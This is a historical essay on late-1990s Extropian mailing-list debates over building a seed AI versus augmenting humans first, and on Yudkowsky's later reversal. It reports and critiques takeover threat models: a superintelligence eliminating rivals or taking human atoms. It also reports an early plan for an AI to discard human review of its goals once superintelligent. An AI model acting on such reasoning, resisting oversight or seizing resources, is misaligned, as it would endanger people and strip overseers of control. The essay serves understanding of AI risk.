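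Den Otter agreed completely. He said he had used "uploading" to mean this whole range of technologies, and he preferred the gradual route because scanning a brain would only produce a copy. He argued that if uploading was harder than AI, it needed extra effort, and people should strongly discourage attempts to build conscious machines in the meantime.

Paul Hughes had been arguing for intelligence augmentation for some time and could not understand why so few others did. Hughes (1999), in *IA vs. AI was*, wrote that this issue, more than any other, had alienated him from the official Extropian and transhumanist movements. He thought little of Moravec, Minsky and the other AI researchers whom, in his view, members worshipped as heroes. Minsky's manners at EXTRO 3 had persuaded him that many such people did not have humanity's interests at heart. That was a poor argument, since a researcher's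 manners do not determine whether the machines he builds are safe.

Hughes had a better argument about the difficulty of AI. He argued that a neuron's chemistry made it more complicated than a transistor, and offered to bet that the first 100-teraflop supercomputer (100 trillion calculations a second) would not pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. He would have won, because computers reached that speed in 2005 and nobody had the software to pass the test. But he was wrong about Moravec, who had based his estimates on a comparison of the retina with computer vision programs, not on equating neurons with transistors. And if AI was as far off as Hughes believed, there was less reason to fear that it would arrive before augmentation.

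More joined in on 28 July, writing that superintelligences would not inevitably want to wipe people out, but that some might. He agreed with den Otter that it made sense to face them from "a position of strength", so he favoured augmenting human intelligence over research into independent superintelligences. Moravec, and Yudkowsky if More had read him correctly, were content for something better to supersede humanity, but More wanted to "*become* something better".

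Den Otter expected the Singularity to follow the first uploads immediately, while More expected a gradual surge, but both wanted augmentation first. The great advantage of augmentation is that people can correct mistakes along the way. Someone who tries an implant can see whether it helps before accepting another, and an early enhancement is worth having even if full uploading never comes. By contrast, the builders of a seed AI might discover its goals only when it was too powerful to stop. Augmented people would also start with human attachments and purposes, though they might lose these if they reshaped their motives as More proposed.

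Bryan Moss questioned the technical side of this plan. He wrote that a software engineer might think a neural interface easier to build than a simulated brain, but a neuroscientist might reply that people knew too little about the brain to connect anything useful to it. He expected researchers to simulate brains first, to study them, and thought that making a brain smarter would require understanding in detail how it worked. Brain evolution might have stopped where it did for some trivial reason, such as the width of the pelvis, in which case improvement would be easy, but he doubted that people would be so lucky. Brown had assumed that useful enhancements would come early and had not said how much intelligence they would add.

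People might also have been unable to choose the order. More was not sure how much they could influence the relative pace of the two kinds of research. Den Otter replied that they would not know until they tried, and that they had nothing to lose. But money and talent spent on slow progress in implants would be lost if somebody else finished an AI first.

### Would a superintelligence need anyone else?

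More and den Otter disagreed about what a superintelligence would do with its power. Den Otter had written that it would see humans much as humans see ants, that it would have no rational reason to help people upload because uploads would become competitors, and that it would try to control everything.

More found this puzzling. He wrote that, by the same reasoning, adults should keep children ignorant because educated children will compete with them. Den Otter had assumed that one mind's gain must be another's loss, which is not how economies work. More would welcome a richer and better-educated Africa as a huge addition to the world's ideas, goods and services. In the same way, uploaded humans would give a superintelligence more partners for exchange. Total control might make sense for an omnipotent being, but he thought omnipotence was a fantasy best left to religions, and that any lesser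 being would still benefit from cooperation.

Den Otter replied on 1 August that peers would have zero value to a mind that could extend itself at will. Such a mind could make more computing modules or try new ways of thinking whenever it met an obstacle. It would have billions of years to solve its problems, and it could delete any desire for company. But other superintelligences might aim to destroy it, and they would use up resources that it might one day want. He therefore made their value negative, say −1, and argued that a rational mind would try to limit the number of its rivals. It would need to be very powerful to do this, but not omnipotent. He concluded that cooperation was "by definition something for the weak and limited".

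Economics offers better support for More's position than one might expect, because two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a superintelligence can produce 1,000 designs or 1,000 parts, and a person can produce 1 design or 10 parts. If the person spends the hour making 10 parts and trades them for 5 designs, he ends up with 5 designs instead of 1. The superintelligence gains too, because it gives up 5 designs instead of the 10 it could have produced in the time needed to make those parts.

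However, the superintelligence gains only 5 designs, which it could produce itself in 18 seconds. If the energy and materials that support the person for an hour could run a second copy of the superintelligence for more than 18 seconds, it would do better to take them, unless taking them took too much effort or it cared about the person. More's argument therefore holds only if the trading partners are hard to replace, or too strong or well protected to rob. Children and African countries are hard to replace, since nobody can turn them into copies of himself. But outsiders who found taking more profitable than trade also enslaved and conquered Africans.

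Den Otter's argument has its own weaknesses. He assumed that a mind could keep growing without losing its unity, that its copies would never become rivals, and that fighting other superintelligences would do it less harm than living with them. The last assumption could easily be wrong if several superintelligences arose at about the same time. He also treated the desire for control as part of rationality, although a mind that valued other people's lives could protect them just as rationally. His reasoning also applies to uploaded humans, so the first people to upload would have the same motive to get rid of everyone else.

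Phil Osborn offered a different reason why a superintelligence would need company. He thought that the universe limited how large a single focused mind could usefully become. He also thought that any conscious mind needed constant outside feedback to stay sane, and that only another consciousness could truly mirror it. Den Otter would presumably have said that a mind able to redesign itself could remove that need, but Osborn doubted that the result would still be conscious. He saw the danger in the transition, when people might build something very clever and strongly motivated that was not yet conscious and so had no need for anyone else.

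Den Otter added that even if he was wrong about rational motives, a superintelligence might have countless other reasons to harm people, so they should experiment with strong AI only after becoming posthuman. Yudkowsky agreed that such a mind would need no peers, but still wanted to build one as soon as possible.

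## Yudkowsky's case for building AI first, and the replies

Yudkowsky made his main case for building AI quickly in a March 1999 thread called "Yudkowsky's AI (again)", four months before the argument over augmentation. He said that the alternatives were worse, though he did not claim that building an AI was safe, and he gave numbers, which he repeated with small changes in July.

### Which would come first

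Yudkowsky's case for building AI first starts from a forecast. In a message that den Otter quoted on 25 March, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of "making it". He expected nanowar before 2015 and thought a seed AI would most realistically reach superhuman intelligence in 2020. His earliest dates were 2003 for nanowar and 2006 for Elisson, the AI he meant to build himself. He thought a human might become a Power in 2025 at the earliest and more realistically in 2040, because becoming one would take far better nanotechnology than one person would need to destroy the world.

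On 23 July Yudkowsky gave a similar list of dates, each marked "CRNS":

- 2015: nanotechnology becomes possible.
- 2020: transhuman AI becomes possible.
- 2040: uploading becomes possible.
- 2060: ordinary people can upload.

In September, Matt Gingell asked what "CRNS" meant, and Yudkowsky explained that it stood for "Current Rate No Singularity". A CRNS date is when a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present rate and no superintelligence intervened. Yudkowsky added that 2020 was his estimate for AI researchers working without him in charge, and that he would like to finish by 2005.

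Yudkowsky chose what to work on by picturing the future without himself in it and looking for the first good event he could hasten. On 1 August he wrote that this "Yudkowskyless projection" put nanowar first, then AI, then uploading, so he worked on AI. If uploading had come before AI, he would have been "a big uploading fan" and treated AI as a toy. He did not oppose augmentation and had written a guide to it, but in April he had told another subscriber that it took too long, because any major enhancement would have to begin in infancy.

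Den Otter pointed out that if nanotechnology was as dangerous as Yudkowsky believed, the five years between 2015 and 2020 were ample time for it to wipe out civilization. An AI that arrived on the CRNS date might therefore be too late, so the plan depended on someone bringing AI forward by several years. Yudkowsky thought he could do that. Gingell, who had skimmed his design, was not impressed. He saw a traditional arrangement of specialized knowledge modules around a central model of the world. No nanowar had occurred by the end of 2015, and Yudkowsky never built Elisson.

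### A coin flip against one in a hundred

Den Otter drew the opposite conclusion from the same forecast. He wrote that any Power "which isn't you" was an unacceptable threat, because you would be completely at its mercy. He argued that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself. Den Otter considered a superior mind much more dangerous than nanotechnology, which he proposed to escape by moving to Mars, where research on uploading could continue. Later that day he expanded the plan to a group that would pool its money and upload simultaneously, since he trusted nobody to go first. Billy Brown objected to the Mars colony because he thought an industrial civilization needed hundreds of thousands of specialists just to keep going.

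Yudkowsky argued that the plan failed even on its own selfish terms. If only one human could ever become a Power, an average person's chance of being that human was one in six billion, and even a very determined person's chance was no better than one in a hundred. Everyone who understood this would sabotage everyone else. A friendly AI would help everybody, including den Otter. Yudkowsky wrote that evening that how Powers would treat people was "a fifty-fifty coinflip", but that even after allowing for the steps needed to get there, this chance was about ten times the combined chance of all other happy outcomes. If his 30% was the chance of reaching any Singularity, the chance of a happy ending by this route was about 15%.

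In late July Yudkowsky repeated the comparison with estimates that favored den Otter's side. He put the chance of a benevolent AI at an "extremely pessimistic" 10% and den Otter's chance of being among the first six people to upload at an "extremely optimistic" 1%, which still made the odds ten times better with AI.

Den Otter asked why the number should be six when it could be 6,000. If half of all serious transhumanists joined, he argued, each would have a much better chance than 1%. He estimated the odds of survival at better than 10% for everyone and up to 50% for those who took part. He also asked whether Yudkowsky would step into a machine that killed its user nine times out of ten. Yudkowsky answered that nobody had offered him better odds. He thought that uploading thousands of people and then raising their intelligence in step had no chance of working. His best argument was that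 by the time anyone had a computer that could run 6,000 human minds, even crude AI programs would have become superintelligent on it.

Larger groups weaken Yudkowsky's 1% figure, and the comparison then depends on the dates and on the coin flip. Suppose, for illustration, that nanowar has a fixed chance of destroying humanity each year from 2015. Humanity would face that risk for five years while waiting for AI and for twenty-five while waiting for uploading. The last column shows how likely uploading must be to turn out well, if humanity survives until then, to match AI's overall odds.

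| Yearly risk of destruction | Chance that an AI is benevolent | Chance of a good outcome with AI in 2020 | What uploading in 2040 needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 39% | impossible, even at 100% |
| 5% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| 1% | 50% | 48% | 61% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 12% |

If the risk of war is high and AI has a 50% chance of being benevolent, Yudkowsky's plan to build AI first has better odds than uploading, even if uploading is perfectly safe. If the chance of a benevolent AI is only 10%, uploading needs a 28% chance of success to match it when the risk of war is high, and 12% when it is lower. Den Otter's most hopeful figure for uploading, 50% for those who took part, would then make it the better choice at either level of risk. Nobody in 1999 had the evidence to choose between these assumptions.

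Yudkowsky also had little basis for the even odds. He explained that the evidence conflicted, since hungry Powers from older civilizations should already have eaten the Earth and kind ones should have sent help. He concluded that one might as well flip a coin. In January 2000 den Otter argued that without hard data people had to assume a 50% chance of extinction by AI. Yudkowsky replied, "That's good enough for me!" Den Otter then said that he thought the chance was much higher and had picked 50% because it was easier to defend.

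A more serious problem is that Yudkowsky treated the odds as fixed. He told den Otter in July that the probability of a friendly superintelligence was "absolute", meaning that nobody could raise it. If that is true, waiting gains nothing. But if careful work could raise the chance from 50% to 80%, it would be worth a delay of up to nine years, assuming a 5% yearly risk of destruction.

A lot depended on whether a Power's behaviour would reflect how it began. Yudkowsky thought that if AI-based Powers were hostile, human-based ones would almost certainly be hostile too. But on 25 March he wrote that people had to weigh the chance that mature Powers would be "sensitive to the initial conditions" against the chance that some early transhuman would run amok. He worried more about the second, so he preferred to start with a machine. He thought that changing the design of a human mind carried a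 high risk of insanity, whereas a programmer could read an AI's source code. Yudkowsky said he would trust Elisson over any human, including himself.

### "That-which-is-right"

When Yudkowsky reminded the list that his first allegiance was not to humanity, Den Otter asked what he hoped to achieve that could justify risking everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky answered more fully on 1 August, saying that he served "an unspecified that-which-is-right". He did not know what was right and thought nobody else did either, but he believed a superintelligence could find out. He therefore saw his job as creating one and protecting it from interference. The superintelligence would then decide whether to replace people or upload them.

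Yudkowsky wrote that he would oppose anyone who advocated human extinction or tried to program it into the first AIs. But he would equally oppose anyone who demanded human survival at all costs, or who built in the laws from Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey orders. He thought both groups would be forcing a human guess on a mind that knew better. In December 1998 he had given a more practical reason for not building in a particular set of values. The programmers might choose the wrong ones, or two of the values might conflict, and the AI might try to remove the source of the conflict.

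Yudkowsky did intend to restrain an AI while it was young. On 25 March he posted part of an unpublished section of his design, with precautions that the AI should keep until it became a Power. One was that a human should review any change to its goals, because a small error could grow and the AI would not want to reverse it. Each precaution came with a reason, and the AI would drop the precaution once superintelligence made the reason obsolete. He described his own conscience in the same way. He said he would never use humanity for spare atoms, but he thought a superintelligent version of himself might decide differently.

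Yudkowsky also called altruism "the default state of intelligence", by which he meant acting on what is right, without any special fondness for people. Selfishness, he argued, was a more complicated emotion that somebody would have to add. Den Otter thought a superintelligence would discard altruism as useless. Yudkowsky asked him why selfishness, which the brain's limbic system produces, was any less arbitrary than honour. The question was a good one, but it does not show that altruism is the default, because a machine might have neither motive and simply pursue whatever goal its makers gave it, like the superintelligence in Bostrom's 1998 example whose only goal was park benches.

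### Would a Power want our atoms?

Billy Brown reached Yudkowsky's conclusion from almost opposite premises. On 26 March Brown wrote that humanity had a very good chance of surviving advanced technology even without an early AI, and that the Singularity was unlikely to be bad for people either. If raising intelligence was easy, he argued, a seed AI would become a Power and move on from nanotechnology to something more exotic before anyone noticed. He could not imagine such a being caring about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". If raising intelligence was hard, no single Power would emerge, and many kinds of transhuman minds would improve themselves together. Either way, he thought people should hurry, because more of them would die the longer immortality took.

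Bostrom replied the next day that if the Power was better off with our atoms than without them, "however slightly", everyone could be dead, unless people had been wise enough to make sure it was ethical.

The amount of matter is trivial. The bodies of six billion people weigh roughly 300 million tonnes, about a twenty-trillionth of the Earth's mass. But Brown's argument works only if those atoms are worth nothing, or less than the trouble of collecting them, and he gave no reason to think so. A mind indifferent to people would have no motive to give up even a tiny gain. Even if it had no interest in human bodies, people would not be safe if it wanted the rest of the planet. Brown's second case is more reassuring, since many minds of similar strength might restrain one another, but he did not explain why they would protect ordinary humans.

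Bostrom's condition also undermines Yudkowsky's assumption that the odds are fixed. If people can make a Power ethical, the chance of good treatment depends on what they do beforehand, and building one as fast as possible may lower that chance. By September, Brown was "very concerned" that AI might turn out to be easy and that "some misguided band of Asimov-law enthusiasts" might build the first one. Bryan Moss and then Yudkowsky answered his message.

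### The Singularitarian list

Lyle Burkhead, a sceptic, found the debate bizarre and told the participants that they were as far out of touch with reality as Scientologists. On 29 March Yudkowsky agreed with him about the Mars colony but defended his own forecast. He asked why, if there was obviously a 1% chance of the Earth's destruction, the chance could not be 10% or 70%. But the fact that nothing rules out a high figure is no reason to believe it. Burkhead had also once tried to interest the list in business and, when he got no response, concluded that Extropianism was not about making money. Yudkowsky answered that being a Singularitarian was about making money for the moment, because the cause had less money than time or brains.

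A week later he started a separate mailing list, which Yudkowsky's *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) announced on 5 April for launch on the 11th. The list's charter dates the launch to "Sunday, March 11th", which must be a misprint, since 11 March was a Thursday. According to the announcement, people had repeatedly complained that the Extropians list had too little discussion of what to do now, that the people talking lacked the resources to do anything, and that too many posts were of low quality.

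Yudkowsky wanted the new list to attract internet tycoons, AI researchers and science-fiction authors. He approved each subscriber himself, and strangers could send him an intended first post or a reason why he should be "begging" them to join. He set standards by supply and demand, so enthusiasts with no money had to meet the strictest ones, while he would relax the dedication requirement for "any random millionaire" who might be interested. Most posts were to be announcements, and members were to treat anything not marked public as semi-confidential.

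The charter excluded philosophy, ethics and morality, along with the question of whether a future was desirable in principle. Members could briefly cite an ethical principle when opposing a specific proposal for immediate action, but otherwise had to take such questions, which Yudkowsky called "entirely legitimate", to the Extropians list.

This was more a division of labour than a split. Yudkowsky recruited on the Extropians list, sent its members the arguments he did not want, and went on debating there all summer. In March 2000 he still signed himself as a member of the Extropy Institute. But Den Otter's main objection was to the goal itself, and he could hardly raise it in the place where the people planning to reach that goal had moved.

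### From the plan to the reversal

In June, while others prepared a timeline of future technology for EXTRO 4, Yudkowsky began to write a plan. He said that "the futurist sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals". He announced the plan, which had a target date of 2010, to the Extropians on New Year's Day in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000).

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed starting with open-source AI software that would help programmers write and debug their code. Businesses would adopt it to save money, and the industry that grew up around it would make a seed AI possible. He preferred 2005 to 2010 as a target date because he now feared that nanotechnology might arrive that early. In case nanotechnology came first, he suggested designing survival stations in space. This was close to den Otter's idea, except that Yudkowsky put the survival of the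 species ahead of that of any individual, including himself.

An appendix describes how he chose between actions. For each action, he multiplied the probability of every possible future by its value and added up the results, though in practice he made only rough estimates. He warned against using this method when small changes in the assumptions would change which action it recommends. His comparison with den Otter passes that test only if the even odds and the high risk of nanowar hold.

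The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, and Yudkowsky added a note that much of the plan was now obsolete. He no longer thought an AI industry was necessary, and a private team would design the seed AI. His view of benevolence was also changing. *Creating Friendly AI* treated it as something for programmers to design. The book-length document is dated 15 June 2001, the day EXTRO 5 opened with the new institute among its sponsors.

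According to the Extropy Institute, Yudkowsky was on the EXTRO-5 panel "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence" with Anders Sandberg, Michael Korns and John Smart. More had drafted the panel questions in March (More 2001, *EXTRO-5*). This panel would discuss whether people could constrain future AIs and why giving up the technology could not work. A second panel would discuss whether people could keep up with AIs by integrating with technology.

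By the end of 2004 Yudkowsky had given up the old position, admitting on another mailing list that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. As a child he had repeatedly heard that intelligence had nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of human beings, and in arguing against it he had made a worse mistake about machines. He now believed that a friendly AI was harder to build than a self-improving one, so somebody had to solve the harder problem first. The word "inevitable" fits his claim that altruism was the default and his confidence that a superintelligence would find out what was right and act on it, though it does not quite fit his posts of 1999, where he gave even odds.

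Yudkowsky examined that confidence in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), which reconstructs an argument he had made in 1997. If life has no meaning, the argument went, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility has no effect on what one should do. One should therefore act as if life has a meaning, and since humans have failed to discover it, they should build a superintelligence that can. His main criticism was that he had assumed any mind that worked out what it should do would feel bound to do it, and that this "should" would be the same as what humans mean by "right". A machine could understand human morality perfectly and not care about it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he traced his change of mind to grasping the general idea of an optimization process, something that steers the world towards particular outcomes whether or not they are good.

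He also withdrew his argument that AI was too urgent to delay. He had not wanted to slow down with so many lives at stake and nanoweapons on the way, but "Nature does not accept even the most righteous excuses". Even if the danger had been real, it would not have made it any safer to build an AI that he did not understand.

Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online debate in January 2026, reported by Mindplex, he said that an AI need not hate people to kill them, because it might just want their atoms for something else. Bostrom had given Brown the same answer. Yudkowsky considered Friendly AI a failed project, since nobody can see how today's models work inside, and proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. In 1999 More had wanted to improve people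 before building independent superintelligences, but he now stressed the danger of doing without advanced AI. He said that everyone is dying of ageing and that AI could help, which was much the same reason Brown had given in March 1999 for hurrying.
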